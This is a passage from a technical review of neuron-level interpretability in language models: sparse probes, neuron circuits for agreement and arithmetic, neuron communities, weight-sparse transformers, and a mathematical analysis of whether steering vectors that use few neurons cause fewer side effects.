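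Stronger features interfere more with one another. A feature spread over $s$ neurons with strength $\sqrt s$ shifts each of those neurons by 1. If $k$ such features are present in a layer of $n$ neurons, each neuron receives $ks/n$ of these shifts on average. In a layer of 100 neurons, keeping that average at 1 or below allows up to 100 one-neuron features at once, 20 five-neuron features, or one feature that uses all 100 neurons. The five-neuron arrangement described earlier therefore offers 480 possible features instead of 100, but only about 20 can be present at a time.

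*Some additional SAE thoughts* describes Cunningham's test of this tradeoff in a simulated layer of 100 neurons, using random features with a fixed number of nonzero entries. The test varied one feature's strength while other features were present and checked whether a parabola predicted that feature's output clearly better than a straight line. Spreading features over more neurons made room for more nearly orthogonal features, but fewer could be present at once before the response became practically straight. The thresholds for "clearly better" and "nearly orthogonal" were somewhat arbitrary, so the direction of the tradeoff is more reliable than any exact number.

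Some features don't need the nonlinearity of the activation function. *Finding sparse linear connections between features in LLMs* reports that in Pythia-70M, a small language model, a linear function of the features before an MLP can approximate a large fraction of the features after it. A dense feature that doesn't need the nonlinearity can pass through the MLP at low strength, which reduces its interference with other features.

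## How much trained models compute with small groups of neurons

A researcher can describe any behaviour in terms of a few neurons by ignoring the rest, but the description is accurate only if those few perform most of the computation behind the behaviour. In early studies, researchers measured how well a probe could detect a feature from a few neurons. In newer studies, they remove a group of neurons, or everything except the group, and measure how the model's predictions change.

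### Probes limited to k neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained k-sparse probes, which are linear probes with at most $k$ nonzero weights. With $k = 1$, the probe has to detect the feature from a single neuron. They probed MLP neurons because these form a privileged basis.

Choosing the neurons is difficult because even a layer of 2,048 neurons contains about 1.4 billion sets of three. For small $k$, the researchers shortlisted the neurons whose average activation differed most between text with and without the feature, then used an optimisation algorithm to find the best set on the shortlist. For larger $k$, they trained a probe on many neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights and retrained it, repeating this until only $k$ were left.

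They scored each probe by combining its precision $P$, the share of its detections that are correct, with its recall $R$, the share of real cases that it detects:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a neuron is active on 100 tokens, 90 of them French, in a text with 120 French tokens. Its precision is 0.9, its recall is 0.75 and its $F_1$ is 0.82. Low precision with high recall can mean that the neuron also responds to unrelated text, or that the model has a broader feature than the researcher had in mind, such as politics instead of politicians.

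The study covered more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, the models represented word pairs such as "social security" with combinations of a few neurons, each of which was also active for many unrelated phrases. A combination can be much more specific than any of its neurons. If three neurons are each active on an independent 1 percent of word pairs, all three are active on only one pair in a million. In middle layers, single neurons seemed to be dedicated to broader features, such as "this is Python code", but the researchers had no way to establish conclusively that a neuron responds to nothing else.

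In larger models, features were concentrated in fewer neurons on average, but not every feature followed this trend. Some gained a dedicated neuron, some split into narrower features, and many stayed the same or changed without a clear pattern.

A probe with few weights can't easily memorise accidental patterns, so its success is better evidence than a dense probe's that the model represents a feature. But a probe's success, whether sparse or dense, doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

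### A circuit for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues directly tested which units Llama 3.1 8B uses by looking for a circuit, a small set of units that carries out a task. The task was to choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". Harder examples put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The team measured performance by $m$, the model's score for the correct form minus its score for the wrong one.

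To find the circuit, they gave each unit an attribution score, an estimate of how much it contributes to $m$. Let $v(x)$ be the unit's activation on one sentence and $v(x')$ its activation on the version with the other number. The basic estimate is

$$\mathrm{Attr}(v) = \big(v(x)-v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

If the activation rises from 1 to 3 and the gradient is 0.5, the score is 1. A single gradient can be misleading because the network is non-linear. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient at several points between the two activations, ten in this case. RelP instead takes one gradient in a version of the model whose non-linear steps are replaced by linear approximations that hold for that sentence.

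Arora and colleagues computed the scores on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring units and tested them on 40 new pairs in the original model. They switched units off by fixing them at their average activation. Let $m(C)$ be the average performance when only the circuit is left on, $m(\bar C)$ when only the other units are, $m(M)$ for the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ with all the units off. Then

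$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. If the full model scores 4, the circuit alone 3.6, the rest of the model alone 0.4 and the model without either 0, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. Completeness detects backups, since a circuit can have a faithfulness of 1 even when the rest of the model can do the same job without it.

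With integrated gradients, circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. With RelP, about 200 neurons achieved nearly perfect scores on both measures. That count includes the same neuron twice if it appears at two tokens, so there could be fewer distinct neurons.

### Why the choice of space mattered

Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE features had used MLP outputs to represent the neurons. The rest of the model receives only these outputs, so they contain everything the MLP contributes. But a single neuron's output vector can have thousands of nonzero entries.

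If only one neuron contributes to an MLP's output, with activation 2 and output vector $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, its contribution is $(1,1,1,1)$. A circuit made of hidden activations needs one unit, while a circuit made of outputs needs all four, and keeping one output preserves only a quarter of the squared length. Arora and colleagues also suggest that the difference arises because only the hidden activations have a privileged basis.

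The comparison is also evidence that the sparsity isn't just a product of the selection procedure. The researchers used the same procedure in both spaces, and if picking the highest-scoring units always produced a small circuit, it would have done so for MLP outputs.

With RelP, the neuron circuits were about as small and faithful as circuits made of SAE features, and tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion. The SAEs were trained on MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, so one trained on the hidden activations could still do better. But the result shows that a circuit of this size doesn't require a learned dictionary.

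The connections between the neurons were less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80 percent faithfulness, so even a circuit with few neurons can be hard for a person to understand.

### Steering groups of neurons

Agreement requires one simple choice, but Arora and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 50 questions that take two steps, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin.

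On this example, 257 neurons had high attribution scores. The researchers picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups. Two neurons formed the "Texas" group, for instance, and four formed a group for saying a capital. They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant:

$$h_i \leftarrow \alpha h_i$$

Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the way the group's name suggested. Suppressing the two Texas neurons made the model name the capital of a different state. Steering the six neurons in the "state" group didn't change the top answer, although their descriptions fitted the task just as well.

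The researchers had a lot of freedom here, since they chose the 23 neurons by hand and picked a value of $\alpha$ between −4 and 4 for each group. They had less freedom in a test on the full set of questions, where they varied a single layer-23 neuron from the group for saying a capital between zero and twice its normal activation. In most of the 50 questions, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

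### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a small group of neurons that several tasks share. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation vector from the month question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114.

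Llama represents the days of the week on a circle at the token for the day itself. But at the last token, where it computes the answer, Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25. The addition happens earlier, in layer 18, so the model doesn't add three days by moving three steps around the circle.

To find the neurons responsible, they first learned a small subspace of the residual stream that holds the answer. They did this by swapping its contents between prompts and checking that the answer changed as expected. If the columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning this subspace and $v_i$ is a neuron's output vector, the share of the vector's length that lies in the subspace is

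$$\omega_i = \frac{\lVert R^\top v_i\rVert}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

For addition, the subspace had 16 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector would have an $\omega$ of about $\sqrt{16/4096} = 0.06$. Only 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons had an $\omega$ above 0.4. Nearly all the neurons above 0.4 for months, weekdays or hours were among these 28.

Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86 percent. Most of the new errors came from sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the threshold missed some neurons. The other layers worked normally throughout, so the 28 neurons account for only one step of the calculation.

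The neurons divide into groups by period. The period-10 neurons track the last digit of the sum, and for 18 + 4 their output vectors add up to a vector that points to 2. Two neurons with a period of 2 track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model gives more probability to neighbouring wrong answers. Each group writes to its own plane in the residual stream, so a few neurons can compute a feature that is not a single direction.

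### Neuron communities

In all these studies, the researchers chose the task. Shilov and colleagues instead searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that work together repeatedly, without deciding in advance what the groups should do. The search had four steps:

1. On each of 10 million prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, they scored every MLP neuron at the last token by $|h\,\partial\log p/\partial h|$. Here $h$ is the neuron's activation and $p$ is the probability of the model's top prediction. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
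2. They linked two neurons if both were among the top scorers on the same prompts much more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
3. They divided the resulting network into communities of closely linked neurons. They did this at six levels of detail and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.
4. They tested the communities on another 10 million prompts by setting neurons to zero.

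The tests measure the KL divergence between the model's original next-token probabilities $p$ and the probabilities $q$ after the intervention:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

If the model was originally certain of the next token, the divergence is $-\log q$, where $q$ is that token's new probability. A divergence of 0.2 then means the probability fell from 1 to 0.82, and a divergence of 0.7 means it fell to 0.50.

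A community explains a prompt if it passes three tests on the same set of layers. Two of the tests leave a few "always on" neurons in place because these neurons score highly on more than a fifth of all prompts. The last column gives the median result for the six neurons that favour vowel-initial words after "an".

| Test | Neurons set to zero in the tested layers | Required divergence | Result for "an" |
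|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community | At least 0.7 | 4.99 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 | 0.053 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 | 3.15 |

The layer test is needed because any group would look sufficient in layers that don't affect the prediction. The medians for "an" come from 8,000 prompts ending in that word, whether or not the community had passed the tests on them. Setting six random neurons to zero had almost no effect. Keeping only the six community neurons and four always-on ones barely changed most predictions. The model can complete some prompts without the community, including set expressions such as "to give you an example".

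The six neurons are partly redundant. On prompts where the community passed the tests, removing any one of them left the divergence at 0.06 to 0.07, about the same as with all six. Removing the strongest two raised it to 0.65, and removing a third neuron raised it to 2.20. Shilov and colleagues compare this redundancy to voting. Because of it, a researcher who tests neurons one at a time could wrongly conclude that none of the six matters. Other communities lack this redundancy. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

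The search found thousands of communities. Some examples are:

| What the community does | Neurons | Layers | Top prediction before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | 9 | "are" → "is" |
| Chooses the ending of an ordinal, as in "22nd" | 21 | 9 | "nd" → "th" |
| Copies a name from the text | 7 | 4 | "Delta" → "location" |
| Multiplies, as in 799 = 17 × 47 | 42 | 4 | "47" → "43" |
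| Makes "fraction" less likely | 2 | 1 | "fractions", 21% → 74% |

Most communities have narrower functions than the first four. Shilov and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 5,000 communities, and it assigned 42 percent to common phrases and 20 percent to suppressing particular words. Grammar accounted for only 3 percent of the communities but 15 percent of the prompts that the classified communities explained.

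### What low coverage means

The communities explained 10.3 percent of the held-out prompts in at least one layer. Coverage fell to 8.7 percent when a single community was required to explain at least four layers, and to 3.3 percent for at least twelve. In a smaller experiment, communities with shuffled members explained about 3 percent of prompts, compared with nearly 10 percent for the real ones. Most of the coverage therefore depends on which neurons are grouped together. These explanations are only partial, because the other layers and attention still work normally.

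The other 90 percent of predictions may also depend on small groups of neurons, which the search could easily have missed. The search covered only the last token, kept five neurons per layer and, at each level of detail, put every neuron in just one community. Its scores also miss important neurons. When Shilov and colleagues ranked layer 18's neurons by attribution on addition prompts, the top 40 included only 17 of Feucht and colleagues' 28 neurons, though for weekdays they included 14 of 15.

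The tests exclude any prompt where removing all the ordinary neurons in a community's layers changes the prediction by less than 0.7, however few neurons the model uses. A model's predictions could also all be neuron-sparse but use a different combination of neurons each time, so that no community recurs.

Some results, however, suggest that part of the computation is spread across many neurons. The researchers left out the last two layers because their scores seemed less concentrated in a few neurons, even on individual prompts, before any grouping. Searching at 14 levels of detail instead of six raised coverage only from 10.28 to 10.37 percent, so finer or coarser grouping is unlikely to raise it much further.

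The 10.3 percent reflects what this search can find, so the true figure may be higher. The evidence for neuron-sparse computation is strong for particular tasks, especially grammar, fixed phrases and arithmetic, but weak for language modelling as a whole. Shilov and colleagues speculate that frequent computations with exact answers get their own neurons because this reduces interference. Frequent computations are also the easiest for their method to find, so the pattern could come partly from the search.

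### Do individual neurons have one meaning?

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire makes a more optimistic argument from individual neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that thezvi quotes at length in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata argues that most apparent polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's meaning branches out during training. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron had unrelated meanings. Superposition, in contrast, would put features that really are unrelated on the same neuron.

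In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job and 7 percent have two related jobs. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a similar exercise on the older GPT-2 XL. Cammarata judged that about 70 percent of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning, whereas a 2023 project had interpreted only 1.7 percent of the model's neurons. The two GPT-2 XL projects used different tools and standards, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

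Much depends on what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines this too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. A common theme is easy to find after seeing a neuron's strongest examples. A stricter test would use the description to predict the neuron's activations on new text. Shilov and colleagues report that Tigges, Kowal and colleagues did something similar for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), also from Goodfire. Short descriptions based on each neuron's role in small circuits could predict its strong activations, but this leaves the weak ones unaccounted for, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

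Some neurons don't fit a single description. *DUNE* (2026), a method for splitting neurons into more specific parts, gives three examples from Gemma 3 270M. One responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, and another to passages about chemistry, biology and software. These examples don't refute the audit of Qwen, because they are illustrations from a very small model and Cammarata expects larger models to have narrower neurons.

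The audit supports using neurons as units of explanation, but it doesn't show that models compute with small groups of them, because a prediction could depend on thousands of neurons even if each had one clear meaning.

### Training models to use few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) took the opposite approach and built the sparsity into the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training update, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few residual coordinates. Rotating the residual stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero, so the residual coordinates are special in these models, unlike in ordinary transformers.

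The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks needs two MLP neurons. One detects an opening quote and the other distinguishes single from double quotes. An attention head then copies this information to the end of the string.

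These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar capability. Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making models larger improves this tradeoff, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce frontier models.

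Later work found similar structure in other sparse models. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a model of ordinary English predicts "eat" for a hungry character through a short chain of readable neurons. Reversing and amplifying the hunger neuron made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

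These circuits describe the sparse models accurately, but they can't show that an ordinary model uses the same ones. The sixteenfold difference suggests that training without the constraint tends to spread the same task over many more connections. Even with the constraint, Gao and colleagues found some concepts distributed over several units that also did other jobs, especially in the circuits for harder tasks. They suggest that a little superposition across small groups may be useful to the model, or that much wider sparse models would get rid of it.

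## The argument that vectors made of few neurons give cleaner edits

If a few dozen neurons account for most of a model's performance on a task, editing only those neurons seems natural. Whether this makes the edit cleaner depends partly on how researchers measure cleanness.

### Measuring a clean edit

Checking that an edit makes the intended change and little else requires measuring its effects on the target, on other features, on the fluency of the text and on the model's general capability. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare 23 methods, most of them forms of steering. A judge model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the target concept, and again for fluency. Standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and language understanding measure capability, and others cover bias, truthfulness and safety. A check that takes less computation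 is perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) compute it for the edited model on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences.

The effect on other features is the hardest to measure, because nobody has a complete list of a model's features. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) substitutes a fixed set of frequently active SAE features in a later layer. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, instead use a list of 67 behaviours, such as conciseness and refusal. They steered three models towards one behaviour at a time, at five strengths, and a judge model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. They measured the side effect on each behaviour as the slope of its score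 against steering strength.

A combined score can hide damage. *AxBench* averages the ratings for concept $C$, relevance to the instruction $I$ and fluency $F$ by

$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives a score of zero. But the score does not depend on whether the model can still do mathematics. Yang and colleagues found steering methods that beat a well-written prompt on this score. When they counted a broader range of side effects, no steering method affected the target more than the prompt did without also doing more damage.

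They also found that side effects generally grow with the effect on the target, so any edit looks clean if it is weak enough. A fair comparison therefore holds the effect on the target fixed and measures how much each edit changes everything else. Some weak edits even improved unrelated scores, and reversing the steering direction removed or reversed the gains, so these edits aren't clean even though they do no harm.

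### The argument and its relatives

The argument for neuron-sparse vectors has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An edit moves every neuron in its vector.
2. Each neuron serves several features.
3. So an edit that moves fewer neurons disturbs fewer features.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) make the closest published version of this argument in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. They say that the activations of an attention head or MLP block mix helpful, irrelevant and harmful coordinates, and that steering the whole block moves them all together. When they steered single coordinates of one attention head in a Llama 2 model, some raised its accuracy on yes/no questions, some lowered it and some made little difference. But "harmful" here means harmful to the task being improved, so the result suggests that moving fewer coordinates can make an edit more effective, not that it makes the edit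 cleaner.

A similar argument is that sparse codes give cleaner edits. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) predicts that a direction built from a few selective SAE features will disturb the model less than a difference in means. In *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026), an autoencoder without a sparsity penalty caused up to 4.9 times as much drift towards or away from untargeted classes as one with the penalty. Neither paper tests vectors made of few neurons, nor does the one-feature French edit in Gemma.

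### How far each neuron moves

The first premise is true but leaves out how far each neuron moves. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a vector of length 8 spread equally over all the neurons moves each by 0.125, while a vector of the same length spread equally over only eight neurons moves each of those by 2.83.

The edit starts at those eight neurons, but their output vectors spread it across the residual stream, and later layers respond.

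### Shared neurons

The second premise can also count against sparse edits. If every neuron served a single feature, changing eight neurons would directly disturb at most eight features. The more features each neuron serves, the more features the same edit disturbs. A researcher therefore has to consider which neurons an edit changes, as well as how many.

*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that sparse edits for different concepts overlap. Its "neurons" are coordinates of attention-head outputs. For each of 150 concepts in Gemma 2 9B, ranging from grammatical patterns to topics, the researchers found 256 coordinates that could steer the model towards that concept. Eighty-one coordinates each appeared in more than 80 percent of these edits. Two edits therefore share more than 50 of their 256 coordinates on average,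 which would almost never happen if the coordinates were chosen at random.

The overlap isn't necessarily interference, since Ernst and colleagues suggest that the 81 coordinates support a process the model uses to express any concept. But it means that choosing few coordinates doesn't by itself stop edits from sharing them, and that calculations that assume randomly placed entries may underestimate how much real sparse edits overlap.

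### The interference sum

To test the conclusion, suppose that a later part of the model reads a feature along the unit vector $u$. Adding $a$ times a unit vector $v$ shifts that reading by

$$u\cdot(x + a v) - u\cdot x = a\,(u\cdot v)$$

The number of neurons in $v$ enters this formula only through the dot product. For random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, the average of $(u\cdot v)^2$ is $1/d$, whether the vectors are dense or have only $k$ nonzero entries of equal size, with random positions and signs. Two such sparse vectors share $k^2/d$ neurons on average, and each shared neuron contributes $1/k^2$ to the average square, so the result is $1/d$ for any $k$.

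Sparsity changes how the interference is distributed. With $d = 4096$ and $k = 8$, about 98 percent of sparse pairs share no neuron, so their dot product is zero. Most of the rest share exactly one neuron and have a dot product of 0.125 or −0.125. Nearly all dense pairs have a nonzero dot product, but its magnitude is typically only 0.016. The table shows what an edit of strength 8 does to 100,000 other features.

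| | Dense edit, dense features | Eight-neuron edit, eight-neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that change at all | nearly all | about 1,550 |
| Typical size of those changes | 0.125 | 1 |
| Changes larger than 0.1 | about 42,000 | about 1,550 |
| Changes larger than 0.5 | about 6 | about 1,550 |
| Sum of squared changes | about 1,560 | about 1,560 |

Making an edit vector sparse can reduce the number of other features it disturbs, but not the average squared disturbance. The number falls only if the other features' vectors are sparse too. If $v$ has eight nonzero entries and $u$ is dense, their dot product is again typically 0.016, so the edit slightly shifts nearly every reading.

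This is likely for MLP neurons, because later layers don't read them directly. If a later layer reads the residual stream with a vector $r$, a pattern $z$ over the neurons shifts its reading by

$$r\cdot\sum_i z_i v_i = \sum_i z_i\,(r\cdot v_i)$$

where $v_i$ is now the output vector of neuron $i$. The reading vector over the neurons therefore has the entries $r\cdot v_i$. It is sparse only if $r$ is orthogonal to most of the output vectors, and in a space of thousands of dimensions most of these products are small but not zero.

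A cleverer arrangement of features can't reduce the average much either. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound for $N$ unit vectors $w_i$ in $d$ dimensions:

$$\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2 \ \ge\ \frac{N(N-d)}{d}$$

With 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the lowest possible average overlap between feature vectors is only about 4 percent below the average for random vectors. An edit can still be unusually clean if the features its vector overlaps with are ones the model isn't using at the time.

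### Length and damage

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, turn the interference sum into a general measure of damage. An edit that changes the activation vector by $\Delta$ shifts the reading along a feature direction $f$ by $f\cdot\Delta$. The average square over all the features other than the target is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f\cdot\Delta)^2\big] = \Delta^\top\Sigma\,\Delta, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[ff^\top\big]$$

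If the features point equally in all directions, the damage is $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2/d$, which depends only on the length of the edit.

On this measure, making a vector sparser can increase the damage. Suppose a researcher keeps only some entries of the target direction, and these account for a share $s$ of its squared length. To move the target as far as before, the edit must be $1/\sqrt{s}$ times as long, which multiplies the damage by $1/s$. In the four-neuron example, using the first neuron alone ($s = 0.64$) increases the average damage by 56 percent.

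Real features don't point equally in all directions. Nguyen and colleagues therefore estimate $\Sigma$ from activation vectors on ordinary text, which makes it costly to move along directions where activations are usually large. A sparse edit can then do better. Suppose the average squared activation is 1 for the first neuron and 9 for each of the other three, and that the activations are uncorrelated with means of zero. The dense edit $(4,2,2,1)$ has a damage of

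$$16 + 9\,(4+4+1) = 97$$

while the one-neuron edit has a damage of 39. The best edit with the same effect on the target is about $(5.88, 0.33, 0.33, 0.16)$, with a damage of 36.8. If instead the first neuron has the value 9 and the others have 1, the dense edit's damage is 153 and the one-neuron edit's is 352. The one-neuron edit wins only when the neurons it avoids are the busy ones.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the measure on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Across six benchmarks, the correlation between damage and accuracy was below −0.9. But they included many steering strengths, and stronger edits tend to increase damage and reduce accuracy whatever their direction. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence that the measure can rank two edits with the same effect on the target.

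### When concentration helps

The sparse edit's concentrated interference is better when even small shifts matter. In the table, at a tolerance of 0.1, the sparse edit disturbs about 1,550 features and the dense edit disturbs 42,000. At a tolerance of 0.5, the dense edit disturbs fewer features than the sparse one, because almost all of its shifts are too small to count. A ReLU with a negative bias has this kind of tolerance, so dense edits could be cleaner in a network that reads its features this way. However, smooth activation functions have no sharp cut-off, and a feature that is already close to a threshold may respond to a small shift.

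Concentration also makes an edit easier to check. A researcher can look up what eight neurons respond to, list the features that might change and test them. Testing the neurons one at a time isn't enough, as Ernst and colleagues show. In Llama 3.2 3B, they found that the effect of a single coordinate didn't grow in proportion to the strength of the edit, and that pairs of coordinates in different layers interacted. Some coordinates that should have made the correct answer more likely made it less likely. A researcher could test all 256 subsets of eight neurons, whereas a layer of 4,096 neurons has more than 8 million pairs alone.

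On the other hand, an edit that changes only a few neurons has to move each of them further. If each neuron normally varies with a standard deviation of 1, an eight-neuron edit of length 8 moves each of its neurons by almost three standard deviations, while the dense edit moves each neuron by an eighth of a standard deviation. But if the neurons vary independently, both edits move the activation vector eight standard deviations along their own direction, and checking each neuron separately would miss this for the dense edit. Rodríguez and colleagues warn that even small shifts can take activations outside the range that the model produced during training.

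A sparse edit does the most harm when one of its few neurons is also important for something else. For example, the name-copying community described earlier depends heavily on one neuron. A sparse edit that happened to change this neuron a lot could stop the model from copying names, whereas a dense edit of the same length would barely change the neuron.

### Side effects in real models

Real side effects are much larger and more structured than the baseline from the random-vector calculation. Ong and colleagues found statistically significant side effects for 33 to 50 percent of pairs of behaviours. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, while random directions changed the scores by about 0.007 points. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from particular overlaps between behaviours rather than from small changes to many coordinates.

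A single pattern, ranging roughly from long, explanatory answers to short ones, explained about 64 percent of the variation in side effects. The side effects had fewer than five effective dimensions by the participation ratio, compared with 23 to 26 in shuffled data. Removing small entries from a steering vector wouldn't help much if the remaining neurons still made every answer longer.

The study also tests how well dot products predict side effects. The cosine between two steering vectors explained at most 19 percent of the variation, and the best of five variants explained 23 percent. The cosine is the same whichever vector comes first, so it can't predict effects that depend on which trait is steered. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant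 effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 percent of cases.

The interference sum allows for this asymmetry if $v$ is the vector that changes one behaviour and $u$ is the vector that reads the other. Ong and colleagues tried this with linear probes as the reading vectors. They also used a linear map to estimate how the steering vector changes over the four or five layers between the edit and the probe. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects for three models and two kinds of test.

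| Prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Cosine between the two steering vectors | 0.14–0.28 |
| Dot product of steering vector and probe | 0.22–0.34 |
| The same, after the linear map | 0.27–0.39 |
| A repeat of the measurement on different prompts | 0.79–0.91 |

Overlap with a reading vector therefore partly predicts side effects, but much of the pattern remains unexplained. Using the true activation shift instead of the linear map improved the predictions only slightly, so imperfect probes are one cause. All these edits were dense, so the study doesn't compare them with neuron-sparse ones.

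### Estimating a vector from few examples

Another argument for sparsity is that it reduces noise. Researchers have to estimate a steering vector from a limited number of examples, and a dense estimate includes errors from every neuron.

Suppose French text raises each of 8 neurons by 2 and leaves the other 4,088 unchanged, while every neuron varies independently with a variance of 1. The squared length of the true shift is $8\times 2^2 = 32$. With $n$ examples per class, each entry of the difference in means has an error variance of $2/n$. For $n = 100$, the errors add up to an expected squared length of $4096\times 0.02 = 81.9$. The cosine between the estimate and the true shift is about

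$$\sqrt{\frac{32}{32+81.9}} \approx 0.53$$

The noisy edit has to be almost twice as long to move the model equally far along the true direction. By the simple length measure, this makes the average damage about 3.6 times as large.

Suppose we now keep only the eight largest entries. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.14, and the largest error among the 4,088 irrelevant neurons is usually below 0.6, so the entries we keep almost always belong to the right neurons. The remaining error has a squared length of only 0.16, and the cosine rises above 0.99.

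Rodríguez and colleagues build a similar selection into training. Their method learns a scale and an offset for each coordinate and adds a penalty for changing them. After each training step, a rule called soft thresholding reduces the size of every change by a fixed amount $\tau$ and sets changes smaller than $\tau$ to zero:

$$z_i \rightarrow \mathrm{sign}(z_i)\,\max(|z_i|-\tau,\ 0)$$

In the example, $\tau = 0.6$ would remove nearly all the noise and shrink the eight real entries from about 2 to about 1.4. They would stay nearly equal, so the cosine would still be above 0.99.

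The advantage disappears if the true shift is dense. If a shift of the same length is spread equally over all 4,096 neurons, each moves by 0.09. The full estimate still has a cosine of 0.53 with the true shift, because the small contributions add up. Keeping only the eight largest entries mostly selects neurons with large errors and reduces the cosine to about 0.04.

More data also reduces the advantage. With 10,000 examples per class, the uncut estimate in the sparse case has a cosine of 0.99. Real steering vectors may need far fewer examples, since researchers often compare two versions of the same text and much of the variation cancels. In Braun's experiments, using more than 150 questions usually changed the vector little. Yang and colleagues found that the difference in means kept a relatively large share of its full effect with only a few examples. These results suggest that noise is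 often not the main problem, though neither study measured how much a cut would help.

### What a linear reader needs

Both premises count coordinates, so they have a fixed meaning only in a privileged basis, such as the neurons of an MLP. The attention coordinates that Feng et al. and Ernst et al. edit don't form a privileged basis, because one matrix produces them and another is applied to them, with only a weighted average over tokens in between. Training may still favour some of those coordinates, as it does in the residual stream.

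The estimation argument works in any known coordinate system where the true shift is sparse, so it restricts the choice of axes less than the premises do.

For a later layer that reads features linearly, the dot products decide how clean the edit is, and they don't depend on the axes. In the four-neuron example, suppose the model reads French along $d = (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$ and formality along $u = (0.6, 0, -0.8, 0)$. Four edits raise the French reading by 5:

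| Edit | Neurons moved | Length | Change in formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along $d$: (4, 2, 2, 1) | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| First neuron only: (6.25, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 6.25 | 3.75 |
| Second neuron only: (0, 12.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 12.5 | 0 |
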